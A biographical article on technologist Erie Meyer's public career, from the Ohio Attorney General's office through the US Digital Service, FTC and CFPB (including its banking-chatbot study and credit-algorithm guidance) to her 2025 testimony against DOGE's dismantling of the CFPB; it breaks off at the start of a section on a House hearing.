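# Erie Meyer: a career in public technology, from the US Digital Service to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

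## From the Ohio Attorney General's office to the US Digital Service

Erie Meyer is an American technologist who has worked for a state attorney general, the White House and two federal regulators. She was on the team that opened the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2011, and she helped start the US Digital Service in 2014. She was later chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission and then at the CFPB, a senior role that involves advising an agency's leadership on technology and recruiting technical staff. Her career spans several of the places where the US government has tried employing its own engineers and designers, at first to fix public websites and later to investigate companies. In 2025 the Trump administration reorganized the US Digital Service for its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and Meyer became a public critic of the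 result.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law against banks, lenders and other financial firms. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened in July 2011. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which dates from 1914, enforces competition law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The US Digital Service (USDS) was a White House technology team that repaired and improved the federal government's own online services, and it had no power over companies.

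### Ohio and the financial crisis

Meyer liked machines from an early age and came to government more or less by accident. In a June 2026 interview with The Capitol Forum, published as *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability, Public Safety* (2026), she recalled taking things apart as a teenager and joining her high school's robotics team. Visits to engineering schools put her off because nothing she saw there seemed connected to the Iraq war or to the people she knew who were enlisting for a job with healthcare. She studied journalism at American University in Washington instead and graduated in 2006.

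Meyer returned to technology through politics when she joined the strategy team at Blue State Digital, a firm that ran online campaigns. There she worked on student loan issues for Senator Ted Kennedy and on She Should Run, a nonpartisan effort to get more women into elected office. She also did technical work for Richard Cordray's campaign for Ohio attorney general. He won in November 2008 and asked her to join him in the office. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies under state consumer law.

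At the Ohio Attorney General's office, Meyer set up the first digital team, led research with the people who used the office's services, and launched a website built on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. ITIF's *Erie Meyer*, a 2014 biography from a Washington technology think tank, calls it the first open-source website of Ohio's state government. By 2017 the description had become "one of the first open source websites in government", a broader claim that is harder to check.

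Meyer told The Capitol Forum that hearing neighbors talk about losing their homes stayed with her. Every day she faced the question of how to apply technical skills to what was "really an economic and systemic problem", and she traces the rest of her career to that question. Her next job fits this account, though people tend to simplify their own histories in hindsight.

### The complaint system

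Cordray lost his bid for re-election in 2010 and went to the new CFPB, first as head of enforcement and from January 2012 as director. Meyer also joined the CFPB, and the Center for Law and the Economy's *Erie Meyer*, her current biography at Columbia Law School, lists her on the original team that launched the agency in 2011. She worked on its Technology and Innovation team and, as editorial director of the digital team, looked for ways to get ordinary people to comment on proposed financial rules. Her biographies most often mention her work on the consumer complaint system.

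The system carries a dispute between a customer and a company, with the CFPB in the middle:

1. A person with a problem over, say, a mortgage or a credit report describes it online or by telephone, names the company and can attach documents such as bank statements. Congressional offices can also refer constituents.
2. CFPB staff check that the complaint is complete and send it to the company, or to another agency if the matter lies outside the CFPB's remit.
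3. The company normally has 15 days to respond. If it needs longer it can say so, and then has up to 60 days to give a final answer.
4. The person reads the answer and can comment on it.
5. The CFPB puts a record in a public database, without the person's name: the product, the type of problem, the company, and whether and how the company responded. Since 2015 it has also published the person's own account, if he or she agrees.

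The CFPB began taking complaints about credit cards in July 2011 and added mortgages, student loans and credit reporting over the next fifteen months. It opened a public database of complaints in June 2012. Federal regulators had taken complaints about banks for decades but did not publish individual records, so customers could not compare banks' records. The government already published complaints about cars and household products, and the CFPB brought the practice to finance and named the companies. The public could now see when a company ignored a customer, and journalists and researchers could look for patterns without asking permission.

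Banks reasonably objected that the CFPB was publishing allegations it had not verified. The agency checks that the person is a customer of the company, but it does not establish who is right. A large bank will also collect more complaints than a small one because it has more customers. The database is therefore better evidence of where problems cluster than of how badly any one firm behaves. The objection is weaker when applied to the exchange between customer and company, since the customer gets an answer whether or not anyone else reads the record.

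When it announced Meyer's appointment, Code for America (2017) wrote that she "launched" the system. ITIF's earlier wording, that she "helped to develop and launch" it, is safer because a whole team built it. In 2025, Meyer told Congress that DOGE had broken the system.

### From open data to the USDS

By 2014 Meyer was a senior adviser to Todd Park, the US Chief Technology Officer, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She worked on President Obama's Open Data Initiatives, which applied the idea behind the complaint database across the government by pushing agencies to release their data in forms that outside programmers could use. She also worked on the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which brings outside technologists into agencies for limited terms.

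The failure of HealthCare.gov changed the scale of that work. The site, built for Americans to buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, barely functioned when it opened in October 2013. The administration brought in engineers from private companies, who helped repair it. *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, placed HealthCare.gov among other failed federal technology projects. The Department of Veterans Affairs had spent an estimated $127 million over nine years on a scheduling system before ending the project, and the government's personnel office had canceled a retirement system after spending about $231 million on it.

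The USDS was an attempt to make the HealthCare.gov rescue permanent. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Our mission*, the idea had been around since 2012, and the crisis created an opportunity to carry it out. Obama announced the team in August 2014. The plan was to hire ten people to work on immigration, veterans' benefits and HealthCare.gov. When the USDS opened an online application during the State of the Union address in January 2015, a thousand people applied. By November 2015 it had about 98 staff.

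It was part of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, and it generally chose its own projects. 18F, a sister team at the General Services Administration, generally waited for agencies to ask for help and charged them for it. In *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, Moynihan interviewed two founding members, Emily Tavoulareas and Kathy Pham, about how the work went. A team usually began with a "discovery sprint", about two weeks spent watching how a service ran and talking to the people who ran it, before proposing any fix. Its members then worked beside the agency's own staff and contractors. The agency's leaders backed them, which let them report problems that those leaders seldom heard about. Appointments ran for two years and could be renewed once.

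Meyer was on the headquarters staff, and recruitment was part of her job. In February 2015 she gave an interview on how government was attracting technical people, FedScoop's *USDS' Erie Meyer on the transformation of federal digital services*. That spring she was helping new recruits find their way through the federal bureaucracy. On a page where staff at 18F (2016) described how they came to work there, a designer who had tried unsuccessfully for jobs at the CFPB and elsewhere recalled then seeing an email from Meyer on a mailing list for women in technology.

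Hiring was an obstacle because technical candidates would not wait for the federal process. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hiring Top Technical Talent from the Private Sector* reports that between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2016, the team cut the time from application to conditional offer from 55 business days to 34, still well above its target of 15. It also cut the personnel security check that followed from 67 days to 20. Engineers and designers, rather than personnel officers, judged the candidates' skills.

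The Personal Democracy Forum's *Erie Meyer*, a conference biography from her time at the USDS, adds that she helped establish the digital service teams at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Education. The Veterans Affairs team's results are better documented. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov*, the department's online healthcare application was a PDF form that most web browsers could not open properly, and 70 percent of visitors who tried to apply saw an error message. Only about 8 percent of applications since 2012 had come in online. The team tested designs with veterans and in June 2016 launched a web form that needed no special software. Online applications rose from 62 a day to more than 500.

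Those figures come from the team that did the work, and they count forms submitted, not veterans treated. Still, submissions rose eightfold after the team replaced a form that had failed for most visitors, so the new form was almost certainly the cause. Meyer's part is less clear, because the USDS credited the department's team without naming individuals, and Tavoulareas was also a co-founder of that team. At the Department of Education, the USDS and 18F rebuilt the College Scorecard, a tool for comparing colleges by cost, graduation rate and later earnings. It drew over 850,000 users in two weeks, compared with 160,000 for the old version in the whole year before, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Helping Students Make More Informed College Choices at Department of Education*, which also omits individual roles.

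### The title of co-founder

Sources describe Meyer's role in founding the US Digital Service differently. The Personal Democracy Forum and Code for America called her a co-founder, as did the trade publication Government Technology in *United States Digital Service Co-Founder Joins Code for America*. FedScoop called her a "founding member". She introduced herself as "a founder" in her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Opening Statement of Erie Meyer* (Meyer, 2025).

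Several other people have at least as strong a claim:

- Park, as Chief Technology Officer, was Meyer's superior and helped assemble the HealthCare.gov rescue.
- Jennifer Pahlka, his deputy from June 2013 to June 2014, had studied Britain's Government Digital Service and argued for an American one. The Federalist Society's *Jennifer Pahlka* credits her with having "architected and helped found" the USDS, and the National Academy of Public Administration's *Jennifer Pahlka* states simply that she founded it, although she left the White House two months before the launch.
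- Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had worked on the rescue, ran the USDS from the start. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Mikey Dickerson, Administrator* (2016) records his appointment by Obama in August 2014.
- Haley Van Dyck, his deputy, is "the co-founder" in the Computer History Museum's *Haley Van Dyck*.

The USDS itself named only Obama as a founder. Tavoulareas and Pham spent six years on an oral history of the agency's origins, and the Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* describes their interviews with more than 40 founders, early leaders and agency innovators. With that many people involved, readers can infer from "co-founder" that someone was there early, but not much about their rank.

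The evidence supports describing Meyer as a founding member of the US Digital Service. Pahlka has confirmed working with her at the White House in 2013 and 2014, the Personal Democracy Forum's biography lists "setting up the Digital Service" among her duties under Park, and she was speaking publicly for the team within six months of its launch. She did not lead it, and no evidence shows that her role was equal to Dickerson's or Pahlka's.

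The claim that she wrote the first line of code at the USDS may well be true, but it has weaker support. It appears in her Columbia biography and in Vanderbilt University's *Erie Meyer*, both from after 2025, but not in the biographies of her USDS years. Neither version identifies the program, so there is nothing to check the claim against.

### Whether government should employ its own technologists

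Meyer stated the view behind all of this work most directly in her 2025 testimony. She argued that the cheapest, fastest and most effective way to modernize federal technology is to "get technical people into government" and then give them authority, and that the slowest and most expensive way is to lose them and then outsource the work. She offered no cost comparison. The failed projects on the GAO's list make it plausible that agencies without technical staff waste a good deal of money, but they do not show what the same systems would have cost with such staff.

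Hardly anyone disputes that skilled people helped the projects they worked on, but there is serious doubt about whether a small elite team can change a large agency or only rescue it now and then. For fiscal year 2017, the government planned to spend more than $89 billion on information technology, and the USDS's estimated budget was $18 million, about one dollar in five thousand. Dickerson himself set out fairly narrow conditions for success, which most federal systems do not meet. In testimony covered by Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016), he said the USDS did best when small teams worked on high-priority projects with supportive agency leaders and in close cooperation with existing contractors.

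The audit that followed, GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016), supports both sides in part. The GAO surveyed the managers of 13 USDS projects, and all nine who replied were satisfied, six of them very satisfied. But the USDS had set performance measures for only one of its goals, which left Congress with little means of judging the program as a whole. The USDS later answered that it preferred to report results project by project, and in May 2024 the Office of Management and Budget repeated that it would take no further action on the issue.

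The model also spread slowly. The president's budget for 2016 had proposed digital service teams at 25 agencies. Six had signed charters with the USDS when the audit came out, and by February 2021 the GAO counted three agencies with teams, including Veterans Affairs but not Education. A lack of funding was part of the reason, since most of the agencies with no plans for a team told the auditors they had not received the money they requested.

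People inside the movement have reached a similar view. The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* draws on discussions with over 100 people, who worried that even a very good team could not change how the rest of its agency worked. Tavoulareas described a related problem to Moynihan: outsiders are useful because they do not share an institution's habits, but those who stay too long pick them up. Short terms protect against that, but people then leave at about the time they have learned how the institution works.

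*United States Digital Service*, a 2018 article in the *International Journal of Communication*, criticized the agency's "start-up" image for helping to embed the technology industry's ideas about itself in the federal government.

Most of this weakens the case for a small central team on temporary contracts, but little of it weakens Meyer's broader claim. The Federation's own remedies include making technologists as easy to hire as lawyers and giving each public service its own lasting team, which would mean more technical staff in government.

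### After the White House

Meyer left the USDS in 2016. That autumn she held a fellowship at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where she studied the role of data in civic life, media and politics. On March 30, 2017, Code for America announced that she was joining its leadership team. Pahlka had founded the national nonprofit to improve public services through technology. Meyer was responsible for its Brigades, local volunteer groups in a network of more than 60,000 people. Jill Bjers, an organizer at Code for Charlotte, said the groups were maturing but their connection to the national network could "still be elusive", and she hoped Meyer would strengthen it.

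During these years Meyer also had her own recruiting network, Tech LadyMafia, a women's mailing list she had founded with Aminatou Sow. The 18F designer saw her email there. *Forbes* put Meyer and Sow on its "30 under 30" list for technology in 2014. Meyer stayed at Code for America for about a year. In June 2018 she returned to regulation as a technology adviser at the FTC.

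## Technologist at the FTC and the CFPB, 2018 to 2025

Meyer joined the FTC on June 11, 2018, as technology adviser to Rohit Chopra, a Democrat who had helped set up the CFPB and had become an FTC commissioner the month before. Five commissioners run the agency, each with a small personal staff, mostly lawyers. Chopra was apparently the first to add a technologist, according to the FedScoop report reproduced in ProPublica's *Erie K. Meyer*. When he announced the hire, he argued that government struggles to hold an industry accountable if it does not understand how the industry works.

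### The Safeguards Rule

Her work in Chopra's office included the Safeguards Rule, which sets out how financial companies other than banks must protect customers' data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required the FTC to write the rule. It covers mortgage brokers and payday lenders, and also car dealers, because many dealers arrange loans and so hold Social Security numbers and bank details. The original version required each company to have a security program suited to its size but left most of the details to the company. The FTC proposed much more specific requirements in 2019, held a public workshop in 2020 and adopted the changes in October 2021.

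Under the updated rule, a dealer that takes credit applications must put one qualified person in charge of security, and that person must report regularly to the board or a senior officer. The National Automobile Dealers Association's notice *FTC Extends Safeguards Rule Compliance Deadline* lists most of the other duties. The dealer must assess its risks in writing, limit and monitor who can open customer files, and encrypt sensitive information. Anyone opening those files must use a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The dealer must also have a plan for responding to a breach and check the security of outside companies that handle its data.

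Dealers told the FTC that the proposal could cost a smaller dealer more than $400,000 in the first year (Kamal, 2019, *NADA Mounts Opposition to Enhanced Safeguards Rule*). That was a trade association's estimate for a draft, and the final rule exempted companies with data on fewer than 5,000 people from some of the paperwork. Two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, still voted against the rule. According to the National Law Review, they called it premature, inflexible and too expensive for small firms, and they saw no evidence of widespread failures by senior managers. Khan, by then the FTC's chair, and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter cited the 2017 breach at Equifax, the credit reporting company, in response. Equifax had been subject to the older, looser rule, so the breach is decent evidence that general wording was not enough, but much weaker evidence about what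 a small dealership needs.

The FTC adopted the changes by three votes to two. The third vote in favor must have been Chopra's, cast before he left the agency that month, because Khan and Slaughter voted for the changes and the other two members voted against. Meyer advised Chopra, but the FTC did not credit any provision to her in its announcement. The rule has outlasted the change of administration, and in June 2025 the FTC issued new guidance on how car dealers should comply, according to the National Law Review's *Where the Rubber Meets Regulation* (2025).

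### Four months as chief technologist

Lina Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021 and filled her top posts with people from Chopra's office. On June 24 she made Meyer chief technologist and a policy adviser, according to Competition Policy International's *FTC Chair Lina Khan Appoints Antitrust Chief*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2021) noted that Meyer's appointment was permanent, while the two Chopra advisers who took over the enforcement bureaus were acting directors.

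Meyer set out her plans at the agency's PrivacyCon event in July. According to Digiday's *Now hiring*, she said the FTC was moving away from a "legalistic approach" to data abuses and that privacy engineers, designers, financial analysts and product managers would work on investigations. She argued that a company can satisfy a legal order by "papering over" its conduct without changing it, so a real remedy might have to alter its business incentives or even its corporate structure. Her case for using technologists in investigations is stronger than her case for restructuring companies. An engineer can record what data an app sends out, which a lawyer cannot learn from the privacy policy, but technical skill does not settle the legal and political question of whether a regulator should restructure a company.

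She had few people to do this with. The FTC had nine technologists, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*, while the data protection authorities of France and Spain had 30 technical specialists each and Germany's had 99, even though those agencies have a narrower job than the FTC. Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, blamed the shortage on low pay and the lack of a career path. To get around its budget, the FTC was trying to borrow specialists whose employers would keep paying them for up to two years.

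Meyer left in October, after about four months, and other people carried out the new approach to investigations she had announced at the FTC. Two senior privacy officials were leaving at the same time, and Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had worked at the FTC, called the departures "a big deal". Meyer's deputy, Stephanie Nguyen, took over as acting chief technologist, and the FTC made the appointment permanent a year later, according to Nextgov's *FTC Announces New Chief Technology Officer and Public Affairs Director* (2022). Nguyen established the agency's first Office of Technology (Georgetown Law, 2025).

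Her biographies give different versions of the second title she held under Khan. Those from Vanderbilt University and the Center for Law and the Economy, both written in 2025 or later, call her "Director of Policy Planning". The official notices use a lesser title. The FTC's *Speaker Bios* (2021), issued while she held the post, describes her as "an Advisor to Chair Khan", and the CFPB, announcing her next job, called her "Senior Advisor to Chair Khan for Policy Planning". The difference matters because the FTC has an Office of Policy Planning, and Khan appointed Elizabeth Wilkins as its director, according to the FTC. Senior adviser is the better title to use here, and "Director of Policy Planning" is probably a loose shortening of it.

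### Technologists inside a financial regulator

Chopra became director of the CFPB in October 2021 and took Meyer with him. The agency announced her appointment as chief technologist on October 13, as MeriTalk reported, and she later also became a senior adviser to the director.

The CFPB's examiners regularly go into large banks and certain other firms to check their records and systems, usually before anyone has accused them of anything. Its enforcement lawyers investigate suspected violations and can sue. Lawyers and examiners had traditionally done both jobs, but *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer* reported that technologists now worked alongside them. The technologists examined lenders' algorithms, checked whether systems complied with federal law, and looked for "dark patterns", screen designs that trick people into choices they did not intend.

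If a lender tells examiners that its software never uses an applicant's neighborhood, a lawyer can ask for the written policy, while a technologist can ask for the model's inputs and test whether other data, such as the store where the applicant shops, reveals the neighborhood.

Meyer described the team in a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing, *Unlocking Government Efficiency Through IT Modernization* (2025). The team hired 25 technical experts, including people from technology companies, computer science professors and a military veteran who specialized in robotics. It also worked with other agencies on pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from one set of candidates. Meyer had dealt with the same recruiting problem at the USDS. The team was still hiring late in her tenure. In November 2024 she spoke at an online session for recent graduates, advertised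 in the CFPB's *Virtual info session* (2024) as a chance to "regulate tech and AI".

The CFPB's 25 technologists were a small group in an agency of about 1,700, though nearly three times as many as the FTC had in 2021. Their effect is hard to judge from outside because examinations are confidential, so nobody can compare the ones that included a technologist with the ones that did not. The case for the team rests mainly on the argument that a regulator cannot check a system it does not understand. Few of the CFPB's critics disputed that, but they objected to what the agency did with its knowledge. DOGE had the team's members dismissed in 2025.

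### The study of banking chatbots

The best-known research from these years is the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published on June 6, 2023. Meyer told Congress that she led the agency's research on bank chatbots, and she gave interviews about the findings that month. The study lists no individual authors, so the evidence that she led it is her own sworn statement, which is consistent with her role at the time.

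CFPB staff drew on customer complaints to the agency, a review of what banks were using, and outside research. All ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots. Most of the industry used at least simple rule-based ones, which offer a menu or match keywords to prepared answers. Some banks were starting to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which compose new answers from patterns in huge amounts of text. The study cited a market research firm's estimate that 98 million people, or 37 percent of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The percentage presumably refers to adults, since 98 million is about 29 percent of the whole population.

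Simple requests generally went well, and the trouble began when a customer had an unusual problem. The study described several ways in which this happened:

- **Loops.** A person who received a debt collection notice for an account that did not exist was told again and again to log in to that account. Another customer went in circles trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due and expected a late fee.
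- **Missed disputes.** Federal law requires companies to investigate certain disputes. A chatbot that recognizes only particular words may not notice that a customer is raising one, or may just repeat the record that the customer says is wrong.
- **Wrong answers.** Language models can produce false statements that sound plausible, which is a legal risk where a company must give accurate information.
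- **Breakdowns and leaks.** Some chatbots froze, and frustrated customers typed private details into chats that hackers could later steal.

In an interview for Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023), Meyer described a customer who had relied on a chatbot's assurance that a transfer had gone through. It had not, and the customer had to pay a fee. Meyer suggested that banks ask whether they would let a teller say the same thing.

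The study is good evidence that these failures happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often. It quotes eight complaints and gives no count of the rest, and people who got a quick answer had no reason to complain. The quoted complaints date from June 2020 to January 2023, so nearly all concern chatbots that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The study's evidence on language models comes from tests of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not of products that banks had offered their customers. In at least one complaint, the customer describes dealing with three chat "agents" about a dispute that nobody opened, and those agents could well have been people.

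Meyer later went further than the published study. She told Congress in 2025 that some of the worst outcomes occurred when people tried to report fraud, and that seniors got stuck in "doom loops". The study does not rank outcomes by type of problem or give the ages of the people it quotes. In 2023 she had told Marketplace that the complaints included people trying to submit fraud alerts, so she may well have been drawing on the wider database, though readers cannot check that from the study.

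In reply, the American Bankers Association reasonably pointed to surveys in which 95 percent of Americans were happy with their bank's customer service. Nearly 32 million people had also used Bank of America's assistant, Erica, by October 2022. But the association's figure covers all customer service, including tellers and telephone staff, and a bank can please most of its customers while failing the few with a serious problem. The nonprofit Commonwealth thought that chatbots could help people who live far from a branch, but 87 percent of the low- and moderate-income people it surveyed preferred to talk to a human.

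Companies still have a real financial incentive to use chatbots, though its size is less certain than the study implies. The savings it cites, about 70 cents per conversation and $8 billion a year, both come from a 2017 forecast.

*CFPB Warns About Risks of Chatbot Use in Consumer Finance* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, described the CFPB's chatbot study as probably the first statement by a regulator on financial companies' chatbots. An endnote in the study states that it imposes no obligations and does not interpret any law, so a later administration had no rule to repeal. The CFPB has since marked its press release on the study as archived.

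### Giving reasons for a refusal

The guidance on credit algorithms had more legal weight because it concerned a duty that lenders already had. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons, in what is called an adverse action notice. The notice lets applicants correct mistakes, shows them what to improve, and makes discrimination harder to hide.

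In May 2022 the CFPB applied this to complex algorithms in a circular, a public statement of how the agency reads the law. A lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying that its model was too complicated to explain. If the lender could not identify the specific reasons for a refusal, it could not lawfully use the model for that decision. A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the agency's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal. Lenders could not tick the nearest reason if the real one was something else.

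An invented case shows what this involves. A lender's model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay and approves anyone at 90 percent or above. The typical approved applicant scores 95 and Ana scores 84, so the lender refuses her. To explain the gap of 11 points, it calculates how much each piece of her data moved her away from the typical score:

| Ana's data | Effect on her score |
|---|---|
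| Four overdrafts in three months | −5 |
| Two new payday loans | −4 |
| Income that varies from month to month | −3 |
| Six years in the same job | +1 |

The lender cannot just tell Ana that her score was too low. "Banking history" would also be too vague, since she would not learn what counted against her. The lender should list the overdrafts, the payday loans and the uneven income in the notice. If Ana had only one overdraft and the bank's data is wrong, she will know what to challenge.

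The figures in the table are less certain than they look, because the separate effects in a complex model are usually estimates that change with the comparison the lender picks. If the lender compares Ana with an applicant who only just passed, her uneven income might matter more than her overdrafts. In its first circular, the CFPB warned that lenders must be able to confirm that such estimates are accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

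The industry's most serious practical objection is based on that warning. A lender might give up a more accurate model because it cannot explain each decision well enough, and some people the model would have approved will then get no loan. That harm is real, but Congress had already accepted it when it required lenders to give specific reasons and made no exception for methods that are hard to explain. Meyer likewise told Marketplace that consumer finance law in general has no exclusion for particular technologies.

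Business groups also objected to the CFPB's use of a circular. An agency that wants to create a binding duty must normally publish a proposal and consider comments, as the FTC did over two years with the Safeguards Rule. A circular skips that process, yet a bank that expects CFPB examiners next month can hardly ignore it. The agency answered that it was only explaining existing law. This is convincing on the main point, because the act plainly requires lenders to give reasons, but less convincing on details such as how specific a reason must be, where the CFPB was making choices that lenders might have wanted to argue about first.

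Guidance is also easy to undo. In May 2025 the CFPB's new leadership withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. But as of late 2026, lenders must still give Ana her reasons, because the act and the regulation that implements it require this with or without a circular.

Both circulars came out while Meyer was chief technologist, and they closely fit her views. The agency issued them under Chopra's authority, and neither carries her name.

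### Technology companies that offer finance

Meyer told Congress that part of her job was to prepare regulators for large technology companies moving into consumer finance. She argued that companies with branches and technology companies offering the same service should follow the same rules. Banks disagreed with the CFPB about much else, but they had good reason to like this argument, since adopting it would put their new competitors under the kind of supervision banks already faced.

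In October 2021, within days of announcing Meyer's appointment, the CFPB ordered Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Square to hand over information about their payment services. In November 2024 it adopted a rule that would have let it examine payment apps handling more than 50 million consumer transactions a year, much as it examined large banks. Technology trade groups sued in January 2025, arguing that the agency had not identified a harm that justified the rule and that the companies were already subject to state regulation and federal consumer law.

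The evidence objection has some merit, because the CFPB was seeking powers over a whole group of companies without showing that each had done something wrong. But bank examiners do not wait for a scandal before they visit, because examinations are meant to find problems before customers lose money. An agency that had to prove harm first could only examine a company after the harm had happened.

Congress repealed the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in May 2025. The companies must still obey the consumer laws that apply to their services. Because of the procedure Congress used, the CFPB cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it.

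## Leaving the CFPB and the dispute over DOGE

Meyer resigned from the CFPB on February 7, 2025, three months before Trump signed that repeal and one day after DOGE staff arrived at the agency. A week after resigning, she gave evidence in a lawsuit to stop the agency's closure.

### From the US Digital Service to DOGE

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that reorganized the US Digital Service, which Meyer had helped to start, as the US DOGE Service. The order gave the new service a mission close to the old one, to improve government software and make agencies' systems work together, but DOGE staff also went into agencies to cut jobs and contracts. Meyer later told Congress that every designer and contracting expert at the US Digital Service had lost their job at the same time. On March 1, DOGE closed 18F, the Digital Service's sister team.

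At the CFPB, Trump fired Chopra on January 31 and made Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acting director. Judge Amy Berman Jackson gave a timeline of the next days in her opinion in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025):

- **February 6:** DOGE staff entered the CFPB's headquarters.
- **February 7:** They gained access to all of its non-classified systems, and the agency's homepage began to show an error message. Elon Musk, the public face of DOGE, posted "CFPB RIP" with a tombstone. That evening Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting head of the agency.
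- **February 8:** Vought told staff to stop investigations and bank examinations. He also told the Federal Reserve, which funds the CFPB, that the agency needed no money for the next quarter.
- **February 9:** The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents CFPB staff, sued.
- **February 10:** Vought ordered employees to stop all work.

The agency then dismissed nearly 200 probationary and fixed-term employees on February 11 and 13, according to a manager's statement in the National Treasury Employees Union's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Declarations* (2025). Meyer told Congress that DOGE fired all of the agency's technologists "in one fell swoop" soon after it arrived. She gave no date, but the technologists probably lost their jobs in this round, because recent recruits from outside government often hold probationary or fixed-term posts.

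### What Meyer told the court

Meyer gave three sworn declarations in the union's case that month, and the later two dealt mainly with data. In the *Second Declaration of Erie Meyer* (2025), dated February 14, she warned that someone would soon delete the CFPB's databases, destroying twelve years of records, including bank examination files, consumer complaints and evidence from investigations. She argued that deletion could also hide earlier misuse, because the logs showing who had opened the files might disappear with them.

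Meyer knew from her own work what the databases held and which services depended on them. She had no first-hand knowledge of a plan to delete them, and said she was relying on press reports and on what people still at the agency had told her.

The same day, Jackson issued an order barring the CFPB from deleting or damaging data, dismissing staff without cause or giving away its reserves. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Halts CFPB Action After Alleged Plans to Delete Database* (2025) connected the order to Meyer's warning, which probably helped bring it about. But the two sides had agreed to the terms, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, and the order did not depend on a finding that anyone had planned a deletion. Later in February, an employee stated that some personnel records "may have been deleted" when contractors'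 systems went offline, a much smaller loss than the one Meyer feared, though nobody can know what would have happened without the order.

In her next declaration, on February 27, Meyer listed 32 cancelled cybersecurity contracts, for services such as virus scanning, email encryption and analysis of access logs. The declaration is part of the National Treasury Employees Union's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Declarations* (2025). She took the list from DOGE's own website, so her evidence did not depend on inside knowledge. The list also includes cloud training and maintenance of network equipment, so "cybersecurity" describes it a little loosely.

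Federal procurement records confirmed a February 13 date for only five cancellations. DOGE did not post the other 27 until February 18, so Meyer suspected that they came after the judge's order. A CFPB contracting officer testified under a pseudonym that the agency had sent notices for more than 100 contracts between February 11 and 14. A simpler explanation, then, is that the 27 may have been among those contracts.

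However, the officer's evidence strongly supported Meyer's larger point. Contractors normally delete government data once a contract ends. The officer used to instruct contractors in the final termination papers to preserve the data, but the agency now required standard wording that left this instruction out. A notice to stop work does not end a contract by itself, and managers were pressing staff to complete the terminations quickly. The government agreed to pause the terminations only until a hearing on March 3.

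Meyer also described the loss of the CFPB's homepage, and Jackson cited her account in the opinion. Meyer wrote that search engines had begun to drop the agency's advice from their top results and that in some cases scam sites had taken its place, but she attached no examples. In an internal email, the agency's chief information officer said Vought had decided to remove the homepage and denied that DOGE staff had made a mistake.

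### The government's answer and the appeals

The government relied on Adam Martinez, the CFPB's chief operating officer and a former colleague whom Meyer said she had respected. He said that security monitoring was continuing, that the complaint website was still up and that the order to stop work was "not unusual". Several employees contradicted him under oath. Martinez had written that members of the team handling urgent complaints were working again as of February 27, but when the team's supervisor contacted every member, none had permission to work.

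On March 28 Jackson granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that officials had been making "a hurried effort to dismantle and disable the agency entirely", and that their late instructions to resume legally required work were probably for the court's benefit. She told the CFPB to preserve its data, reinstate the probationary and fixed-term staff, withdraw the contract terminations and let employees do the work the law requires.

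The main issue on appeal was whether courts could hear such a case. In August 2025 a divided appeals panel ruled for the government. The majority held that unions must challenge job losses through a separate process for federal employees. It also held that courts can review only specific actions, and that the other plaintiffs were instead challenging an "abstract decision" to close the agency, which they had inferred from many separate actions. Judge Pillard dissented, arguing that this would leave courts powerless to stop a president from abolishing agencies. The full appeals court set the panel's ruling aside in December and heard the case in February 2026.

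The government then offered a smaller cut that would keep 556 people. In April 2025 it had tried to dismiss more than 1,400, over 90 percent of the staff. Some reports described the new plan as a cut of two-thirds and others as a cut of about half. Both are correct, because the agency had 1,723 positions in fiscal year 2025 but only 1,174 people left when it filed the plan, according to Mondaq's *CFPB workforce restructuring plan*.

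On June 19, 2026, the appeals court refused to let the cuts go ahead immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* that the court had upheld the 2025 injunction. The court sent the plan back to the district court for review (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). In July, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing, with no final ruling on whether the administration had broken the law.

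### The House hearing

Meyer took her criticism to Congress on April 29, 2025, at a House subcommittee hearing on modernizing federal technology. The Democratic minority had invited her. The other witnesses, Suzette Kent, Margie Graves and Maria Roat, had been senior federal technology officials in Trump's first term.

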